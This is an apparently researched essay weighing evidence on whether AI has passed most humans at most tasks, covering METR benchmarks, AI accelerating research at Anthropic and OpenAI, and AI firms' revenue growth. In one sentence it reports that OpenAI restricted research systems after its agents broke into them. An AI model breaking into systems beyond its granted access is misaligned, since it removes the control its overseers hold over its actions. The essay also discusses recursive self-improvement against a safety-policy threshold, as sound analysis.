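The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify, unlike much of what people do. In METR's November update, whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure", Kinniment and colleagues tried to correct for this by including some tasks whose results depend on judgment.

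In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's staff to score. This is a small part of METR's own research. A good design must measure something important, be practical to run and be hard to pass by a trick, and no program can check all of that. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reports of the first result differ slightly. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote instead that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a milder criticism because a flawed design may still contain a useful idea. Faisal's version also fits better with METR's grades. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes METR as calling the performance of newer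 models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. His response is reasonable given the small sample. Faisal notes that METR used only a few judgment tasks and mostly estimated how long people would need for the tasks in the new suite. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

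METR had also seen poor judgment in earlier testing. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, even though its improvement was roughly on trend.

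These results are stronger evidence against the arrival of powerful AI than against the Delhi claim. Most people could not design an evaluation that METR would use either, so a model that fails to do so may still be better than most humans. The philosophy result is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on which people outscored the models. It is a small counterexample to the Delhi claim if they were ordinary adults, but if they were trained philosophers, it shows only that AI had not reached the level of specialists.

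"Judgment" also covers skills that are improving at different speeds. Forecasting an election takes judgment, and AI has matched professional forecasters. But forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, and AI can practice on thousands of past questions with known outcomes. Nobody has a comparable collection of research plans that have been correctly judged. The evidence so far suggests that AI takes longer to reach human level where feedback is scarce, not that it can't get there.

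### What "most humans" and "most things" can mean

Whether AI has passed "most humans for most things" depends on which people and which tasks are included. Passing "most humans" at a task can mean beating the median adult or beating the median person who does it for a living. The second standard is much higher in specialised work.

"Most things" can mean more than half of separate tasks, complete projects or whole jobs. It can cover only work done on a computer, or all mental work, including teaching a class, calming an angry customer and noticing that a machine sounds wrong. Amodei spoke of "cognitive capabilities", which rules out physical strength but not the thinking in physical jobs.

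The table applies the evidence to six readings. "Crossed" means AI was better than the named people at more than half of the named things.

| Reading | By February 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult, self-contained computer tasks from skilled jobs | Crossed | Crossed |
| Median professional, self-contained computer tasks | Probably crossed | Crossed |
| Median professional, complete projects on a computer | Well ahead | Probably still ahead |
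| Median professional, whole jobs on a computer | Ahead | Ahead |
| Median adult, all mental work including work with people | Ahead | Probably ahead, with few direct tests |
| Best specialists in most fields, working alone for weeks | Ahead | Ahead, though parts of mathematics are close |

AI had already met the easiest interpretation of Amodei's claim when he made it. In October 2025 the best model matched or beat experienced specialists in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons, which covered 44 occupations. The median adult could not have come close to that across so many occupations. Amodei said that a small number of years remained, which implies that he meant a harder standard.

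The second reading is close. GPT-5.2's score suggests that AI had passed experienced professionals by December 2025, two months before the speech, and the median professional is presumably easier to beat than someone with 14 years' experience and a strong record. But this was one test, run by the company that made the model, and the tasks came with unusually clear instructions. The medical and forecasting results of 2026 strengthen the evidence because they cover different kinds of work, and an outside body scored the forecasting.

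The Remote Labor Index makes it very unlikely that AI could do half of complete projects in February 2026. The success rate was 2.5% in October 2025 and would have had to rise twentyfold in four months. The evidence for December 2026 is less clear. According to Faisal, METR's update found that leading models could complete software tasks that take people about a working week, which is longer than the index's median project. Yet none of the six models in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. By then, AI may have been able to do half of well-defined software projects but not half of most other kinds.

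AI is further from doing whole jobs, because a job includes finding out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and learning from mistakes over months. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. Agents that can't yet complete most of these tasks can't do most of the jobs at OpenAI.

The fifth reading is the hardest to judge because nearly all the tests involve work on a computer. GDPval excludes manual work and conversations between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need human interaction. An adult of average ability does many of these excluded tasks well, including training a new colleague or looking after a difficult child. There is no good measure of how close AI is to doing them, so the confident forecasts for computer work do not apply to them.

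The last reading in the table is powerful AI. The Riemann proof shows that AI can contribute at the highest level in one field. Results on METR's judgment tasks and METR's conclusions about Mythos 5 suggest that models still need people to choose directions and notice bad ones.

### Why one crossing date misleads

Amodei told Patel that the frontier was a little uneven but roughly where he had expected. Comparisons with people suggest that it is very uneven. In the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, METR reported that models could not design an evaluation its staff would use.

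Because AI is better at some tasks than others, it can do many individual tasks before it can do whole jobs. Suppose, for example, that every job requires 20 kinds of task, that AI can do a job alone only if it is good enough at all of them, and that its strengths are spread at random.

| Share of tasks AI does well enough | Share of jobs it can do alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
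| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An AI that can do half of the tasks can do hardly any of the jobs, and it must be able to do almost 97% of the tasks before it can do half of the jobs. Real weaknesses cluster in certain kinds of work rather than occurring at random, so AI would be able to do some jobs sooner than the table implies and others much later. But the gap between reaching half of the tasks and half of the jobs could easily be years, and Amodei's wording fits either milestone.

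Amodei's argument about doublings has the same difficulty. It depends on a single ratio of human level to present capability, but the ratio differs from skill to skill. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of task length for daily work at 80% reliability, which are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extended from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 41 is 5.4 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, daily work at OpenAI would reach today's level on METR's tasks about 19 months later.

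That assumes both kinds of work improve at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If he is right, the delay is growing, and forecasts for ordinary work based on doublings on METR's tasks would be too early by a wider margin each year. OpenAI's figures are more encouraging, because success on its staff's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Both can be true if AI is improving quickly at real work and even faster at tidy work.

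*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, searched METR's records of AI agents at work for properties of tasks that explain why the agents do so much better on some than on others. It found little or no support for any explanation it tried. According to the analysis, this is mostly due to the limits of its method and data, but is also some evidence that no simple, measurable property of a task accounts for the pattern. How easily a result can be checked is still the best rough guide to which tasks will lag, and it would have predicted the success in mathematics and the difficulty with designing evaluations.

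## Evidence from inside AI companies that AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei argued in January 2026 that human-level AI would probably arrive sooner than the past trend implies, because AI had begun to help build its successors. A company can use its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Its researchers then find improvements sooner, so the next model is better or arrives earlier, and helps them more than the last one did. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI designs and trains its own successor, recursive self-improvement.

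For the loop to bend the trend line upwards on a logarithmic chart, AI's contribution to research has to keep rising. If AI made research 20% faster and never did better than that, the line would become steeper once and then stay straight.

### From faster coding to faster research

A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how little it can help to speed up only part of a process. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

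overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a quarter of the work goes three times faster, for example, the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.75 + 0.25/3) = 1.2 times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

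An AI that did half of the work instantly could only double the overall speed, because people would still have to do the other half.

In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models gave Anthropic an overall speed-up of 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months before. If AI made the work it was used for three times faster, the share of work it was used for would have grown from about 7% to between 20% and 25%. The estimate is modest for a company where AI was already writing nearly all the code. Amodei told Patel that a model writing 90% of the lines is a "very weak criterion", far short of it doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks.

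### The trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. But the result applies to early-2025 models and to developers with little practice using them. These developers also knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help.

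When Patel raised the trial in February 2026, Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous. He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results every few months when it launched a model. Launches are a better test than people's feelings, but they reflect everything that went into a model, including more compute. A 5% speed-up, his figure for the previous summer, would be too small to detect in them. His reply and the trial's result can both be right, because the trial ended before the models he was describing existed.

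According to Kwa (2026), an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not run another randomised trial. Their unwillingness to work without AI suggests that the tools had improved a great deal. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR estimated their own speed-up at around twofold, but the earlier trial had shown this kind of self-assessment to be unreliable. METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions poorly.

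### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published far more data in *When AI builds itself*. The post reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though elsewhere it gives 2024 alone as the baseline for the same figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

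The volume of code is a poor measure of progress. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and in METR's trial developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. People also write things they would never have bothered with when code takes less effort to produce. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

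Most importantly, coding is only part of research. Kwa estimated how much the rest matters with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on both code and everything else. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output grows as the square root of the code they produce:

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

After allowing for some wordy or barely useful code, Kwa settled on about 2.5. These are Kwa's own views, and some colleagues at METR disagree. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and faster coding does not give them more of it. To account for this, Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall research speed grows as the researcher speed-up to the power of 0.55, if compute stays the same. The table applies both steps to Anthropic's figures, without the allowance for wordy code.

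| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher speed-up | Overall research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

An eightfold increase in code therefore less than doubles research speed. Even so, the model gives a speed-up of about 60% for the quarter in which Amodei estimated 15–20%. Either he was being cautious or much of the extra code was of little use. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling and said it came mostly from engineering, not research judgement.

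Staff gave much higher estimates. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read strictly, the claim would require AI to be worth as much as letting every employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. It calls that very unlikely.

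The Institute's post also includes tests of research skill. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, AI agents spent a total of 800 hours on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

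Both tests set the goal in advance, so they don't measure how well a model chooses what to work on. Anthropic tested that more directly with 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another copy of Claude judged whether it was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview's step was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Using only moments when the researcher had gone wrong favours the models, though. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement between models, but the 64% does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

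Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As Claude produced more code, human review became the new bottleneck. A reply to Kwa on the forum LessWrong described something similar in product development, where AI let people test more ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Measuring the models' progress avoids having to estimate what a line of code is worth. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees.

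METR's main public result uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

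Some of this acceleration may be Anthropic catching up. Its models had improved comparatively slowly before October 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Training aimed at the benchmarks could also have raised the scores.

The shape of the increase is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. A jump could come from one unusually large or well-designed model, but a loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to change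 the growth rate.

The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 70% to the old pace. At the lower estimate of 1.4, it adds about 30%. Both figures are well above the 15–20% Amodei gave in February, as one would expect if the loop were getting stronger.

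But AI probably did not start the acceleration. By Amodei's estimates, it was speeding up AI research by between 5% and 20% when the faster growth began in October 2025. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI linked the faster growth in 2024 to reasoning models.

Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic says it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is understandable. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

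Anthropic described the speed-up more cautiously in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher, although it thought it more likely to be lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A doubling is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

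### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve both through better methods and because companies train them with more compute, so doubling overall progress without extra compute would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Discovering methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more help to keep the same pace. Cotra therefore suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast.

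That is close to the highest estimates in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, which reached 12 times in October. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Amdahl's law also makes a tenfold speedup hard to believe. Researchers can work ten times faster only if AI removes at least 90% of the time their work used to take, including time spent thinking, discussing results and deciding what to try. Yet METR found that AI had not carried out any major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

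Under Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used, making researchers about 3.5 times faster is enough to double the pace of research. The difference between 3.5 and 10 comes almost entirely from assumptions about how labour and compute combine, which nobody has measured well. If Cotra's assumptions are right, either AI is already doing far more than the public evidence shows or Anthropic's index overstates progress.

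METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its researchers hand over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) states that by mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, and very little of their output was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed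 successfully.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, covers how often agents succeed with no such help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

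Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. By Amdahl's law, writing that code will hold back the whole process more and more as watching training runs gets easier.

These are real tasks that researchers wanted done, so they are better evidence of AI's usefulness than benchmarks are. But OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time people would need, and it warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The table understates progress if they gave agents harder problems as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which problems to avoid.

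The report also includes a hypothetical question, in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. Cotra points out that making one person ten times faster is worth more than having ten people, because a large team has to coordinate. A researcher who worked ten times as fast with agents should therefore be willing to give up over 90% of the team. The answers suggest that agents have a large benefit at OpenAI, but one far smaller than tenfold.

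*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and its researchers' use of AI and output of code have risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled out. If AI were doubling the pace of research, one might expect more experiments. The objection has some force, though experiments need compute, and OpenAI restricted some of its research systems from July after agents broke into them. Researchers could also be running better experiments rather than more. However, Amdahl's law predicts a plateau when coding gets faster but the computing needed for experiments does not.

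Faster progress at OpenAI could have causes other than AI. On 24 November METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in the company's pre-training results. gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated human research all at once. gw does not claim to have proved it, but the explanation fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said publicly about the model of that period.

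### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

On 21 November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the OpenAI figures with METR's chart, using the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He calculated that the horizon implied by METR's trend is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

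It is possible to check roughly where the short OpenAI horizon comes from. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the success rates above, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is slightly longer than the roughly 12 minutes implied by one of Naam's comparisons, in which a horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's. At 50% reliability the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rates, but at 80% it barely grew. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they come from extending the curve well below the shortest task in the data. They still matter, because an employer cares more about 80% reliability than 50%.

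The gap in length remains at either a 50% or an 80% success rate. Thirty-three times 12 to 16 minutes is about seven to nine hours. METR's 50% horizons are about five times as long as its 80% ones, so the equivalent 50% horizon would be 33 to 44 hours, which is 15 to 20 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

Naam responds to three objections. One is that he estimated horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using horizons that METR had measured. The estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two or three, but an error of that size would narrow the gap without closing it.

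Public benchmarks do not support the objection that Anthropic is far enough ahead of OpenAI and Google to explain a factor of 33. Anthropic's own figures cannot settle the question. The company reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, but it did not say how long those tasks would take a person, and another copy of Claude judged the results. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

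The third objection is that some of OpenAI's tasks may be impossible. METR checks that people can do its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something unfixable, or forget to give it access to a file. This matters most at high reliability. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

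A larger part of the gap may come from whose working time is counted. METR measures how long a task takes a capable newcomer, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows its systems, dividing the 33-fold gap by those factors leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold. This adjustment, together with a few impossible tasks, could account for most of the difference in length.

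The two measures also define success differently. METR gives an agent clear instructions and scores the result by computer. OpenAI counts a task as an unaided success only if nobody steps in, and a researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded alone. Naam is therefore right that METR's hours do not translate directly into hours of a company's work, but his comparison does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

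Naam's claim about growth matters more for Amodei's forecast, because a constant gap would only delay the date, while a widening one could delay it indefinitely. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. But that is only four months, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegated during that time. Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks has also doubled since March, which is evidence against a widening gap. METR found weaker performance on judgement tasks, which makes a widening gap plausible, but the company data do not yet establish one.

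### Whether the Delhi forecast needs the loop

Amodei's prediction in Delhi did not depend on AI speeding up AI research. METR's time horizons had been growing exponentially since 2019, and for nearly all of that time AI contributed almost nothing to AI research. Even in the summer of 2025, Amodei put its contribution at only 5%. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days from February 2026, it would reach a working month after 16 months, with no further help from AI.

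If the loop had immediately sped up research by another 20%, the wait for AI that can do a month-long software task would have fallen from 16 months to about 14. A 1.9-fold speedup would have cut it to less than nine. These estimates assume that growth in task length would speed up as much as Anthropic's index did, which is uncertain. Even doubling the pace would save only about eight months, because the goal is so near.

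The speed-up saves more time on goals that are further away. If AI's time horizon on ordinary company work really is 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, closing the gap would take about five more doublings. That would take 22 months at one doubling every 131 days, or 11 months at 1.9 times that pace. But AI speeds up the remaining work least, because AI companies still leave choosing research directions and judging results mostly to people.

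The loop could become necessary to maintain the current trend if the growth of compute slows. If compute grew 2.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, methods would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast as before to keep effective compute on its old path. METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly that large, so AI's help with research could make up for the limits on chips and money for a while. Capability would then continue on its old trend instead of accelerating, so the loop's effect wouldn't be visible on a chart of capability.

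## Revenue and adoption as signs of capability

Amodei thinks AI is on two exponentials. The first is the growth in what models can do, and the second, which lags behind it, is diffusion, the spread of AI's use across firms and the economy. He made the same distinction at the Delhi summit. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) quotes him as saying there that even if AI stopped improving, its economic impact "could be much greater than it is", because adoption takes time. Unlike capability, revenue has an agreed unit, and Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue to Patel as evidence that both curves are steep.

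### Tenfold a year

Amodei says Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. These appear to be run rates, which estimate what a company would earn in a year at its latest pace. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two.

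The revenue Anthropic booked in those years was much lower, at $41 million, $386 million and $4.6 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). A company growing this fast earns far less over a whole year than its December sales imply. But booked revenue also grew nine- to twelvefold a year, so both measures show the trend.

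In February 2026 Amodei guessed that the curve would bend "somewhat this year". The table shows what happened. Its first two figures come from Amodei, and the August 2025 figure comes from Anthropic (2025). The figures for the end of 2025 and May 2026 come from Patience (2026), *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The February figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the last two come from Ehsan.

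| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $0.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| August 2025 | Over $5 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion |

Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every two months in the first five months of 2026, and about every six and a half months in the next five. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that booked revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year.

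Amodei was therefore right about the second half of the year, but the slowdown will not show in the annual totals. Even if Anthropic sells no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, eleven times its 2025 revenue.

The slowdown also supports his caution about buying compute. He had told Patel that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough for tenfold growth and got fivefold growth, and the third quarter's pace was slightly below fivefold. By buying less, he accepted the opposite risk, that Anthropic would be unable to serve all its customers, which also happened. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and that this spending was a main cause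 of its operating loss. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources, cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. According to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, total revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and insiders blamed the later standstill on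 customers who had not increased their spending.

OpenAI's models kept improving in those two months, and GPT-6.2 Astra is near the top of the main capability indices. But several early testers disliked GPT-6.2. One recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, though he was very impressed by how well GPT-6.2 operated a computer. Two months is a short period, but it shows that a company's sales can stall while its models' test scores rise.

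### What else moves revenue

Sales are harder to game than benchmarks as evidence of capability. A developer can train a model for a well-known test, but it can't easily get thousands of firms to keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. About 250 of them paid more than $10 million. Firms usually give bills of that size some scrutiny, although they do waste money on fashionable software.

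Revenue growth is much weaker evidence of how fast capability is growing, because many other things affect it, including price. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen by 52% instead of 47%. If a company halves its prices and usage doubles, its revenue stays flat.

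Market share matters at least as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter largely to its models losing ground to rivals in practical use, and mentions claims that demand is seasonally low in those months. Customers choose between the models on sale, so a company whose model has improved over the past year can still lose business if a competitor's has improved more.

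New products can add revenue quickly too. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annual revenue by February 2026, almost a fifth of the company's total, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Claude Code sells because models have become good at programming, so its revenue reflects capability. OpenAI's growing advertising business is different, since advertisers pay for the size of an audience and not for work the model does.

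Most of the apparent revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September came from differences in accounting. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that news outlets had reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion instead of $50 billion because of this difference. The higher figure, which OpenAI's investors had wanted for comparison, used Anthropic's method and was almost level with Anthropic's $71 billion.

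Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). It did, by a wide margin on the published figures and a narrower one when both companies' revenue is counted the same way. If OpenAI's $70 billion stayed flat in October, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 7% that month, half as fast as Anthropic's alone. The combined figure is a better measure of demand for AI because customers switching between the two companies don't affect it.

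### Patel's objection

In the February interview, Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He said employers worldwide pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring a person is slow and risky. An AI should be much easier to bring in, he argued, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. An employer that finds one good model can also hire as many identical copies as it likes without risking a bad hire. If firms still prefer people, he argued, the most likely reason is that people can do things the models can't.

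Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. Any developer can set it up easily, but individual developers and start-ups adopt such tools many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase and the tool has to pass security and compliance checks. Someone has to persuade executives who don't follow AI closely that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then someone has to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Amodei said big firms were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but "not infinitely fast".

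This is good evidence that diffusion is real. The start-up and the large company can buy the same model on the same day, so a difference in capability cannot explain why one starts using it months after the other. But diffusion explains a delay of months, not why firms that already have the tool keep hiring people. Patel has no procurement department, and he still pays people for text-only tasks. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does about a "seven-out-of-ten job".

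Some of Amodei's other examples of friction look more like missing abilities. He described a company whose old software for checking code before release needs rewriting. The model can rewrite it, he said, "but I have to tell the model to do that". A good engineer would notice the problem and fix it, or at least mention it. Security reviews would slow down even a perfect AI, but a model that needs someone to point out the work is less capable than the employee it might replace.

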